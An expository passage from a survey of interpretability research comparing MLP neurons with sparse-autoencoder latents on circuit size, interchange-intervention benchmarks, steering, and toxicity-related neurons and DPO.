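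Many recent models use a nonlinear function called SiLU, which multiplies a number x by σ(x), a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with x. At x = −1.28, σ(x) is about 0.22, so the output is about −0.28. This is the lowest point of the curve, where the slope is zero. A method that multiplies x by the slope would therefore give x an attribution of zero, although changing x to zero would raise the output by 0.28. RelP holds σ(x) fixed at 0.22 and multiplies x by it, which gives the correct attribution of −0.28.

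RelP also holds attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. Where the model multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the gradient to avoid counting the result twice. If the numbers are 3 and 4, an ordinary gradient would credit each with the full 12, for a total of 24, whereas RelP credits each with 6.

Because of these simplifications, RelP can miss some effects, such as a neuron's influence on which words the model attends to. But researchers use RelP only to choose the units. They measure faithfulness and completeness on the original model, so choosing the wrong units would worsen the scores.

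There is good evidence that RelP's estimates are more accurate than a plain gradient's. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with the exact method on a task in which a model must identify who received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for the plain gradient and 0.956 for RelP.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons chosen with RelP had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues conclude that circuits made of neurons are as small as circuits made of latents. The result also held when they chose the units without using the paired sentences, which matters because most behaviours have no obvious opposite from which to build such pairs.

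RelP improved the latent circuits much less, helping slightly with the SAEs on MLP outputs and not at all with those on the residual stream. A circuit found by any of these methods gives only an upper bound on the number of units needed, so another method might find smaller latent circuits and reopen the gap with neurons.

Arora and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs with 16,000. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of MLP neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates, and in Gemma-2-9B they were also substantially smaller. The comparison between neurons and SAE latents is less decisive, because Arora and colleagues say only that the neurons approach the latents' performance and remain competitive with it. Using the wider SAEs made little difference to the size of the latent circuits.

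### Why RelP did not help in Pythia-70M

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also applied RelP to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using the SAEs that Marks and colleagues had trained. They still found that about 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

| Model | Units | Attribution method | Units needed | Share of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
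| Pythia-70M | SAE latents and error units | Integrated gradients or RelP | About 100 | Most |
| Pythia-70M | Coordinates | Integrated gradients or RelP | About 1,500 | Half |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neurons | RelP | About 200 | Nearly all |

This is probably because they followed the earlier set-up, in which "neurons" are coordinates of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. RelP did make these circuits somewhat more faithful than integrated gradients had. But a better attribution method can only rank the coordinates better, which won't make a small set sufficient if the information is spread over a thousand of them.

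The two models also differ in size and design, so the table doesn't prove this. Arora and colleagues suggest that MLPs with a second up-projection, which Llama has and Pythia lacks, may let a model store more features while keeping its neurons' activity sparse. Tracing circuits of MLP neurons in Pythia-70M would show how much of the difference comes from the units rather than the model.

### Reading the neurons in a circuit

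A circuit of 200 neurons is small compared with the model, but Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It contains even more connections. When they started with the 1,000 most important neurons and removed the weaker connections, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

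Some of the neurons are also difficult to label. One neuron in the agreement circuit responds positively to plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for the task. Another responds positively to the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino", and negatively to plural verbs and nouns in other languages. Both of its roles relate to plurals, but it doesn't represent a single concept as clearly as researchers would like a latent to.

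Arora and colleagues also traced a task that requires two steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They kept each neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total for the model's top five answers, which gave 257 neurons. Using automatic descriptions that Choi and colleagues had produced, they then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups:

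- the word "capital" (six neurons)
- the word "state" (six)
- Dallas (two)
- Texas (two)
- saying the name of a capital (four)
- saying "Austin" (three)

These groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found with transcoders in a different model. To check the labels, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons led the model to name the capitals of other states.

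This is good evidence that some neurons represent intermediate steps, and that researchers can find them without training a dictionary. But it doesn't show that 23 neurons account for the behaviour. Arora and colleagues chose those 23 for their descriptions and left out the other 234, or 91% of the circuit. A cut-off lower than 0.5% would also have included more than 257 neurons in the circuit.

Subject-verb agreement is also an unusually simple behaviour, because the model only has to carry one piece of information, singular or plural, from the subject to the verb. A few units could plausibly do this under many different ways of dividing the model into units. Arora and colleagues compare circuit sizes for neurons and latents only on this task, so their results don't show whether neurons would do as well on behaviours that involve many concepts at once.

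### An agreement circuit with 18 neurons

There is evidence that a useful circuit for subject-verb agreement can be even smaller. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is" in Pythia-1B. The final circuit contains 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons are at the subject and respond strongly to plurals. The head carries the information to the end of the phrase, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb, though some of them push towards the wrong one.

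Yao and colleagues scored the circuit by its necessity and sufficiency:

- **Necessity:** In the intact model, the preference for the correct verb was 3.48, measured as a difference in log probability. Setting the circuit to its average activations lowered this to 0.76, a drop of 78%.
- **Sufficiency:** Giving the circuit the activations from a sentence with the opposite subject moved the preference from 3.48 to −2.29. Changing the subject itself would have moved it to −3.48, so the circuit produced 83% of the full effect.

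The 18 neurons are not directly comparable with the 200 in Llama. Sufficiency is an easier test than faithfulness, because the rest of the model runs normally instead of staying at its average. The attention head also accounts for much of the behaviour, with a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68% by itself. Adding the 18 neurons raises these figures by 11 and 15 percentage points. Yao and colleagues used a supervised search to find one direction in the head's 256-number output that had about the same effect as the whole head. This part of the circuit is therefore compact, but it is neither a neuron nor an SAE latent.

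The circuit was also partly chosen by hand. Yao and colleagues started with neurons chosen by RelP, added a few by other methods to get 21, then removed three that made little difference. They don't claim it is complete. A second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number, and they left out the first MLP layer because disabling it damaged the model in general.

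The circuit still works on some sentences that weren't used to find it. Its necessity was 67–86% on three other sentence templates and 73% on examples from Wikipedia, but it failed when an adverb was added. Pythia-1B is from the same family as Pythia-70M, so this also makes it more plausible that the 1,500 "neurons" in Pythia-70M reflect the choice of coordinates.

The number of neurons needed to account for a behaviour depends on how long the model has trained. Pythia-1B had 99% accuracy on agreement at step 2,000 of 143,000. At step 8,000, about 42 neurons at the subject were needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. By step 18,000, about 21 were enough. The number rose again to about 41 at step 50,000, but circuits generally became smaller during training across this model and ten versions of Pythia-410M. Two models with equally good grammar could therefore have neuron circuits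 of different sizes.

### Whether a task has one circuit

All these agreement circuits come from averaging attributions over sentences with the same structure. Li and Subramani tested whether more varied tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, also have a stable set of important neurons. The neurons shared across a task's examples are only a small part of those selected on any one example.

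Setting a task's shared neurons to zero reduced accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more, on average, than setting another task's neurons to zero. When Li and Subramani built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 points. Neurons are therefore fine-grained enough to distinguish tasks, even though the examples within a task mostly use different neurons.

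Which neurons end up in the circuit also depends heavily on the attribution method. Li and Subramani used both RelP and a version of integrated gradients. On average, only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. With this overlap, two circuits of 100 neurons each would share about 28.

They also compared neurons with latents in Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE with 16,000 latents on the residual stream after each layer. The table shows their results when they kept the top 10% of units on each example. "Reuse" is the share of an example's units that belong to the shared circuit. "Specificity" is the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit minus the accuracy it loses when they remove another task's, as a percentage of the task's original accuracy.

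| | MLP neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Units kept on each example | About 24,000 | About 1,100 to 3,100 |
| Average size of shared circuit | 2,242 | 226 |
| Average reuse | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Average specificity | 29.7% | 28.3% |

The latent circuits were about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits, with similar necessity and specificity. Much of that difference may come from how Li and Subramani selected the units, which makes it weaker evidence that latents are more compact than it looks. Because most latents are inactive on any given input, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of only those whose activation differed between the two inputs in a pair, but they took the top 10% of all neurons. This left about 8 to 22 times as many neurons as latents on each example, before they looked for units shared across examples. A smaller set of neurons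 might have been just as necessary. Comparing the top 1% of neurons with the top 10% of latents would be fairer, because both lists would then contain a few thousand units.

Li and Subramani used SAEs that left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and they kept this error in place when they removed latents. Most of the latents' advantage in reuse came from one task, addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons.

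A small circuit shared across examples can also miss the latents that determine the model's answer. In one task, the model reads a sentence about two people and must name the one who receives an object. Removing the 256 latents shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top 10% of latents chosen separately for each example made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the wording of the template, while the latents that select the name differ from one sentence to the next.

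## Changing one concept without changing another

A small circuit that accounts for one behaviour can also contribute to others, so changing it may change those too. An engineer who wants to correct one fact needs units whose effects are limited to that fact. Fereidouni and colleagues' erasure experiments tested selectivity by weakening a concept. A stricter test replaces one value of a concept with another and checks whether related concepts keep their old values.

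### Swapping Tokyo into Paris

Researchers call this replacement an *interchange intervention*. While a model processes one input, they set some of its units to the values those units have on another input. Suppose we think that certain units represent the country a city is in. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record those units' activations at the token "Tokyo".
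2. Run it on "Paris is in the country of". At the token "Paris", give the same units the recorded activations and leave all other units alone.
3. Check whether the model answers "Japan".
4. Make the same replacement in "Paris is in the continent of", and check whether the model still answers "Europe".

Each unit takes a value that the model produces, which isn't always true when researchers set units to zero. But the mixture of Paris and Tokyo values may be one the model never produces.

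*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this test into a benchmark. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each, such as country, language and time zone. The *cause* score is the share of trials in which the target attribute takes its new value, and the *isolation* score is the share in which the other attributes keep their old values. The final score is the average of the two.

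An intervention that changes nothing scores at least 50% on this measure, because its isolation score is perfect and the measure averages the isolation and cause scores. It scores higher if the two cities often share the target attribute, because the "new" value is then often the same as the old one.

### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) compares latents with "neurons" on two concepts, a city's country and its continent. The paper uses "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of the residual stream at the city's token, not MLP neurons. It uses 40 cities that GPT-2 small could place in the right country and continent, which gave 1,600 pairs for each task, with 20% kept for testing.

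A learned mask selects the units by giving each one a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its activation comes from the second city. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives the desired answers, and gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1. Coordinates and latents are selected in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer than many others.

The upper reference was *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns a rotation of the residual stream as well as a mask. Suppose that the sum of two coordinates encodes the country and their difference encodes the continent. Swapping either coordinate then changes both attributes, but after a 45-degree rotation each attribute has its own axis. Unlike an SAE, DAS learns its directions from examples of the desired answers.

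The four SAEs were a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a ReLU SAE by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research whose training also penalised changes to the model's predictions. Training for the second Apollo SAE penalised changes to later layers as well. The table gives percentages for layer 1.

| Units | New country | Old continent kept | Country task score | New continent | Old country kept | Continent task score |
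|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 | 48 | 97 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 49 | 97 | 73 |
| Apollo SAE, second | 86 | 33 | 59 | 32 | 82 | 57 |
| Apollo SAE, first | 84 | 24 | 54 | 24 | 81 | 52 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 37 | 52 | 45 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 99 | 96 |

Only the OpenAI SAE came close to the coordinates. At layer 5 it scored 70 on both tasks, compared with the coordinates' 73 and 72, while DAS again scored 94 and 96.

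Reconstruction error explains some of the poor scores. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced GPT-2's layer-1 activations with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction, without swapping any latents, the model named the right country only 56% of the time. It did so 95% of the time with the OpenAI SAE and 1% of the time with the second Apollo SAE. The 1% figure is hard to reconcile with the 86% success rate after swapping some of that SAE's latents, so one of the two may be wrong.

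Even the coordinates and the OpenAI SAE may have barely separated country from continent. The coordinate mask replaced 89% of the coordinates on the country task and 12% on the continent task, which is close to replacing everything on the first and nothing on the second. If 46% of the pairs share a continent, replacing everything on the country task would always give the new country and would keep the old continent 46% of the time, for a score of 73. Replacing nothing on the continent task would also score 73. The coordinates and the best SAE both scored between 71 and 73, which is consistent with little separation, though this is only an inference from the pattern of scores.

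DAS clearly did better, so a rotation can separate the two attributes for these cities. But the test pairs use the same 40 cities as the training pairs, so DAS may have learned partly about individual cities rather than about countries in general.

### Counting the replaced units

On the country task at layer 1, the mask replaced 89% of the coordinates but only 1.5% of the OpenAI SAE's latents. On the continent task, it replaced 12% of the coordinates and 0.7% of the latents. These percentages are shares of very different totals, so they don't by themselves show that the latents are more compact.

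Chaudhary and Geiger don't give the dictionary sizes, so we can only work out how small the dictionary must be for the SAE to replace fewer latents than the coordinate mask replaced units. On the country task, the coordinate mask replaced about 684 units, and the SAE replaced fewer latents only if its dictionary had fewer than about 45,600. On the continent task, the coordinate mask replaced about 92 units, and the SAE replaced fewer latents only if its dictionary had fewer than about 13,200. The table shows the counts for two possible dictionary sizes.

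| Task | Coordinates replaced | Latents replaced, if 32,768 in total | Latents replaced, if 131,072 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, country | 684 | 492 | 1,966 |
| Layer 1, continent | 92 | 229 | 918 |
| Layer 5, country | 676 | 1,016 | 4,063 |
| Layer 5, continent | 94 | 557 | 2,228 |

With 32,768 latents, the SAE would be more compact than the coordinates on the country task at layer 1. The coordinates would be more compact in the other three comparisons, and in all four if the SAE had 131,072 latents.

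Training didn't penalize the mask for the number of units it replaced, so the mask could include units that had no effect on the answer. The counts therefore don't show the minimum number of units an edit would need. However, they show that a small percentage of a large dictionary can be more units than a large percentage of the residual stream.

### Larger models and newer SAEs

Huang and colleagues had earlier tested Llama2-7B with an SAE of 16,384 latents on the residual stream. On entities not seen in training, the SAE latents scored 48.6%, no better than changing nothing. Masked coordinates scored 52.2%, DAS 56.5%, and a version of DAS also trained for isolation 60.1%. The selection method may partly explain the SAE's low score, because they chose latents with a classifier that predicts the attribute but chose coordinates by training directly on interventions.

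Replacing more units generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score. The best version of DAS could score well with only 4% of the dimensions, or about 164 directions. None of the five supervised methods separated certain pairs of attributes, such as country and language, and even ideal units might not separate them.

Karvonen and colleagues later adapted RAVEL to compare SAEs with one another, using a learned mask over latents. On Gemma-2-2B, recent SAEs do better than the one on Llama2-7B:

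- *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for one set of SAEs, with a cause score of 0.698 and an isolation score of 0.736.
- *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs, though an SAE with a frozen random encoder still scored 0.63.
- *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) measured a cause score of 0.655 for a public SAE with 16,000 latents.

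These results include no scores for any kind of neuron, so they show progress among SAEs but not an advantage over neurons. *C²R* (2026) found that RAVEL scores stayed about the same under a training method that reduced feature splitting and absorption. Representing a concept with fewer latents may therefore not make it easier to change that concept without changing others.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared latents with coordinates on larger models, using interchange interventions on data other than RAVEL's. In one task, a model answers multiple-choice science questions. They assumed that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then finds the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option in one question and the second in another, and the two questions use different letters. Swapping the second question's position into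 the first should make the model give the letter of the first question's second option. Swapping in the answer letter instead should make it give the letter of the second question's right answer. Another task tests whether the model carries a one when it adds two numbers.

They selected coordinates and latents with learned masks. In these tests, too, their "neurons" are residual-stream coordinates. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

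| Model and variable | Coordinates | SAE latents | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, answer letter | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 88 (94) |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer position | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 76 (88) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer letter | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer position | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
| Gemma-2-2B, carried one | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, carried one | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

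Latents did clearly worse than coordinates on the science questions, and on average no better on addition. This is stronger evidence against SAEs than the GPT-2 result, because it covers two larger models and several variables. But it is weak evidence about compactness, because the scores don't depend on how many units the mask selects. DAS usually did best, though methods that aren't limited to a rotation may do better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on this benchmark from methods that used non-linear functions in training.

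### Editing with two latents

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, limited the number of units directly. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". To change one attribute, such as the recipient's name, they removed one latent from an activation and added one from another sentence. They then checked whether the model predicted the same next word as when they inserted the real activation from a sentence with that attribute changed.

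For comparison, Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary with one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "Mary" is the average activation on sentences where Mary is the recipient, minus the average on all sentences. Two kinds of SAE, TopK and gated, did almost as well as these supervised directions when trained on the same type of sentence. Plain ReLU SAEs were markedly worse, and those trained on general text were worse still.

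Two latents can therefore be enough for a selective edit. But the successful SAEs were trained only on sentences from one template, and each TopK SAE had three active latents per activation, matching the three attributes in the task. A general-purpose SAE has to represent many other things. The experiment also edited the activations of attention heads and had no neuron baseline, so it doesn't show that latents work better than neurons.

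### Groups of MLP neurons

A concept that takes many neurons may still have a simple representation if the same neurons always work together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for such groups with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They recorded the MLP neurons of one layer on many tokens and put the activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then looked for two smaller matrices such that

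A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z defines a group by giving every neuron a weight, and Y gives the amount of each group on each token. The amounts can't be negative, so groups can be added but not subtracted. Shafran and colleagues kept the largest weights in each group and set the rest to zero.

Suppose three neurons have activations (2, 2, 0) on "Monday" and (1, 0, 1) on "Tuesday". The Monday activations are 2 times the group (1, 1, 0), and the Tuesday activations are 1 times the group (1, 0, 1). The first neuron responds to both days, but each group responds to only one.

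Real weekday groups showed a similar pattern. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons that all seven groups shared raised the model's scores for every weekday by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in the Thursday group raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the scores for the other days by between −1.7 and 0.6. The neurons found only in the Tuesday group worked less well. Amplifying them raised the score for "Tuesday" by only 0.5 and mainly lowered the scores for the other days.

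To test steering more widely, Shafran and colleagues amplified groups in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B while the models continued the words "I think that". A language model scored the results for fluency and for how well they expressed the intended concept. Groups did better than SAE latents in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions learned from labelled examples. Groups also detected concepts about as well as public SAEs, and better than SAEs trained on the same activations with the same number of units.

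The steering result is good evidence that MLP neurons can work well in combination. However, the comparison used a random sample of 100 latents from the public SAEs, so it doesn't show what well-chosen latents could do. The main steering tests also used only 100 groups per layer, and Shafran and colleagues haven't shown that the method works with thousands.

Whether a group of neurons is compact depends on whether we count the group as one unit or count each neuron in it. If a group used 1% of the 9,216 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, naming those 92 neurons would take about 740 bits, and their weights would take another 736 bits at 8 bits each. The total is much more than the 16 bits needed to name one SAE latent, but far less than the roughly 18,000 bits needed to specify that latent's direction, which someone without the SAE would also need.

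### Directions from labelled examples

An engineer who already knows which concept to change doesn't need an SAE. The simplest method subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activations should push its output towards the concept. Steering with an SAE latent works the same way but uses the latent's direction instead. Both methods use one direction per concept, so the edits are equally compact.

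The difference of means can include unwanted concepts. If most of the toxic examples are also informal, adding this direction will make the model more informal as well as more toxic. An SAE might separate the two, which would make it worth training if its latents steered better.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. A language model gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent, helpful reply that doesn't express the concept scores 0.

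*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the general conclusion and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, based on tests of Gemma-2-9b-it with labels from Stack Exchange forums. Both results could be right, because an SAE's performance depends heavily on which latent someone picks.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, show how much this choice matters. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, steered the models with individual latents, and scored the results as *AxBench* does. Their selection method amplifies each latent and measures how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changes. They compared it with an earlier method from Arad and colleagues, which checks whether a latent promotes the words associated with it.

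| Choice of latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Arad and colleagues' method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in top token's probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection at least doubled the average score on all three models, but even the best scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents and kept the one that steered best, which may exaggerate the gain. The scores in the table are 41%, 37% and 13% higher than the earlier method's. The 52.5% improvement they report over that method is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection.

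### Whether readable latents steer well

Wang and colleagues used the same 90 SAEs to test whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score, then compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs on interpretability and steering. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.298, where 1 means they agree on every pair and −1 means they disagree on every pair. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

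The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of 520, τ was −0.22, though with only 15 SAEs at each level, this could easily be chance. When Wang and colleagues used only the latents selected for steering, the overall τ fell to 0.08, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a readable latent steers better than an unreadable one from the same dictionary. Arad and colleagues come closer to that question, finding that few latents both capture a pattern in the input and have an understandable effect on the output. Both results suggest that an engineer who wants to change a concept should test a latent's effect on the output before trusting its description.

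## Toxicity as a test case

Toxicity is less clear-cut than whether a subject is singular or plural, or which country a city is in. But engineers have practical reasons to detect and suppress it, and researchers have looked for it in both neurons and latents. The sets of units they report range from a single latent to more than 100,000 neurons. Much of that range comes from differences in how they defined toxicity, how they chose the units and what they did to those units.

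### What toxicity labels cover

Toxicity labels cover several kinds of text. All three neuron studies below use the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, which labels each comment as toxic or not, with subcategories for severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and hatred of identity groups. A threat such as "I know where you live" may share no words with an insult or a slur.

Automatic classifiers also disagree about what is toxic. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle et al., 2024) compared seven classifiers with Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, to find a public replacement for it. Perspective labeled 55.7% of the texts toxic, while the other classifiers labeled between 6.0% and 87.8% toxic. Agreement with Perspective, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.01 to 0.66. Some of the classifiers were trained on data on hate speech or offensive language, which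 explains part of the disagreement. Still, a unit that matches one classifier's toxicity labels may not match another's.

Suau and colleagues also cite earlier findings that Perspective produces many false positives and is very sensitive to profanity and the names of identity groups. With labels like these, a unit that responds only to swear words can look like a good toxicity detector, even though it would miss hostile sentences that contain no offensive words, such as "People like you shouldn't be allowed to have children".

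Suppose a unit is active on every text with profanity and on no other text, and that 5% of non-toxic texts contain profanity. If 60% of the toxic texts contain profanity, the unit's AUROC is 0.775. If 90% do, it is 0.925. If none do, because the toxic texts are all politely hostile, it is 0.475, slightly worse than chance. The unit is the same in all three cases, so a high score may mainly reflect how common profanity is in the dataset's toxic texts.

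"Toxic" can also have a wider meaning. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a "toxic persona" latent, which concerns a model's character, not just toxic text. Counting the latents for that persona would not measure how compactly latents capture toxic text.

### Neurons that promote toxic words

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream to recognise toxic Jigsaw comments, and it reached 94% accuracy. They then compared the probe's direction with each MLP neuron's down-projection column, which is the direction the neuron writes to the residual stream. Of the model's 98,304 neurons, they selected the 128 whose columns were closest to the probe's direction. Other cut-offs gave similar results, so 128 is not an estimate of how many toxic neurons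 the model has.

Lee and colleagues determined what a neuron promotes by checking which words its column makes more likely. One neuron promoted swear words, another words like "delusional" and "arrogant", a third "disgrace" and "coward", and a fourth sexual terms. The neurons therefore seem to divide toxicity into parts, some of which involve contempt rather than profanity.

They tested directions one at a time, subtracting a multiple of each from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. Subtracting the column of the neuron that promotes swear words lowered the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. They scaled each direction so that perplexity rose by a similar amount, from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

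Subtracting one neuron's column is therefore enough to reduce toxicity considerably. But Lee and colleagues subtracted it whether or not the neuron was active, and many other neurons can write in a similar direction. The result is good evidence that the direction promotes toxic text, but weaker evidence that this neuron was responsible for that text.

Lee and colleagues also studied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common training method that makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely and the other less likely, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. After DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, the toxicity score was 0.208. The model's weights had barely changed, and the toxic neurons' columns were still there, but these neurons were less active. The researchers concluded that DPO had taught the model to avoid activating them.

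To check this, they multiplied the input weights of the seven neurons closest to the probe by ten, which makes those neurons respond much more strongly. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, with no increase in perplexity. Amplifying seven neurons is therefore enough to make the model toxic again, but it doesn't follow that DPO had reduced toxicity mainly by making those neurons less active.

### How much toxic neurons explain

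In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in four models. They applied DPO to each model, then set selected neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. If DPO works by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, changing those neurons alone should remove most of the toxicity.

They selected two sets of neurons. The first contained the 256 neurons whose columns were most similar to a toxicity probe. The second, smaller set contained neurons whose ten most promoted words included at least one that GPT-4o judged toxic. The table gives average scores from Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, on the same 1,199 prompts.

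| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect | Smaller set | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 59 neurons | 19.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 14 neurons | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 7 neurons | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 3 neurons | 0.4% |

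Toxic neurons explain a minority of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from small changes in a very large number of neurons. In each model, slightly more than half of all MLP neurons contributed less to the probe's direction after DPO. When Yang and colleagues set all 123,898 of these neurons in Gemma-2-2B to their average post-DPO activations, toxicity fell to 0.260, a drop 94% as large as the one DPO produced.

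Small changes in many neurons can add up to more than larger changes in a few. For example, if DPO lowered the toxic contribution of each of 256 neurons by 0.01 and that of each of 120,000 others by 0.0001, the first group's total drop would be 2.56 and the second's would be 12.

Choosing the neurons most similar to the probe also leaves out some that add toxicity. In these models, an inactive neuron often has a slightly negative activation. If its column points away from toxicity, the negative activation reverses that direction and adds a little toxicity. In Gemma-2-2B, changing the neurons that point towards toxicity and have positive activations lowered the score only from 0.488 to 0.470. Also changing those that point away from toxicity and have negative activations lowered it to 0.337.

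These results weaken the claim that DPO works mainly through a few toxic neurons, but they don't mean that Gemma needs 123,898 neurons to represent toxicity. DPO discourages large departures from the original model, which probably spreads small changes across many neurons. The count therefore reflects how DPO works more than how compactly the model represents toxicity. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the probe's single direction from Gemma's last layer, toxicity also fell to 0.260, though perplexity rose much more.

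A single direction may still be too simple to represent toxicity. Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 Medium into three directions, each promoting different toxic words. Most neurons pointed towards toxicity along some of these directions and away from it along others. Lowering such a neuron's activation could reduce one kind of toxicity and increase another.

### Dampening neurons that detect toxicity

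Suau and colleagues chose neurons by what activates them instead of by what they write. They recorded each unit's highest value in each of 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences, then calculated how well that value separated the two groups. Their method, AURA, multiplies every unit with an AUROC above 0.5 by

2 × (1 − AUROC)

A unit with an AUROC of 0.8 therefore keeps 40% of its value, and a perfect detector would be set to zero. Fereidouni and colleagues later applied the same method to latents, but to erase other concepts.

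In the seven models Suau and colleagues tested, the smallest multiplier was roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so the best single unit had an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.90. A single unit can thus detect this dataset's toxicity fairly well. These AUROCs may be somewhat high, because Suau and colleagues used the same 2,500 sentences to pick the best of several hundred thousand units or more and to score it. Using the highest value in a sentence also favours units that respond to one offensive word.

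They counted more than MLP neurons as "neurons." They read values before the nonlinearity, included the coordinates of the MLP output, and, in models with two up-projections, counted the outputs of each separately. This gives 1,048,576 units in Mistral-7B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons.

AURA also sets no limit on how many units it changes. Even if no unit were connected to toxicity, about half would score above 0.5 by chance, or more than 500,000 units in Mistral-7B. AURA would barely change most of these, but calling them all toxic neurons would be misleading. In MPT-7B, setting every unit that scored above 0.5 to zero raised perplexity from about 6 to over 1,000.

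A simpler method, halving only the highest-ranked units, gives a better idea of how many units matter. In MPT-7B, Suau and colleagues could halve up to about 4,000 units, or 0.6% of those considered, while preserving perplexity. With the best settings, halving reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. Halving random units left toxicity almost unchanged, so the ranking finds units that matter for toxicity.

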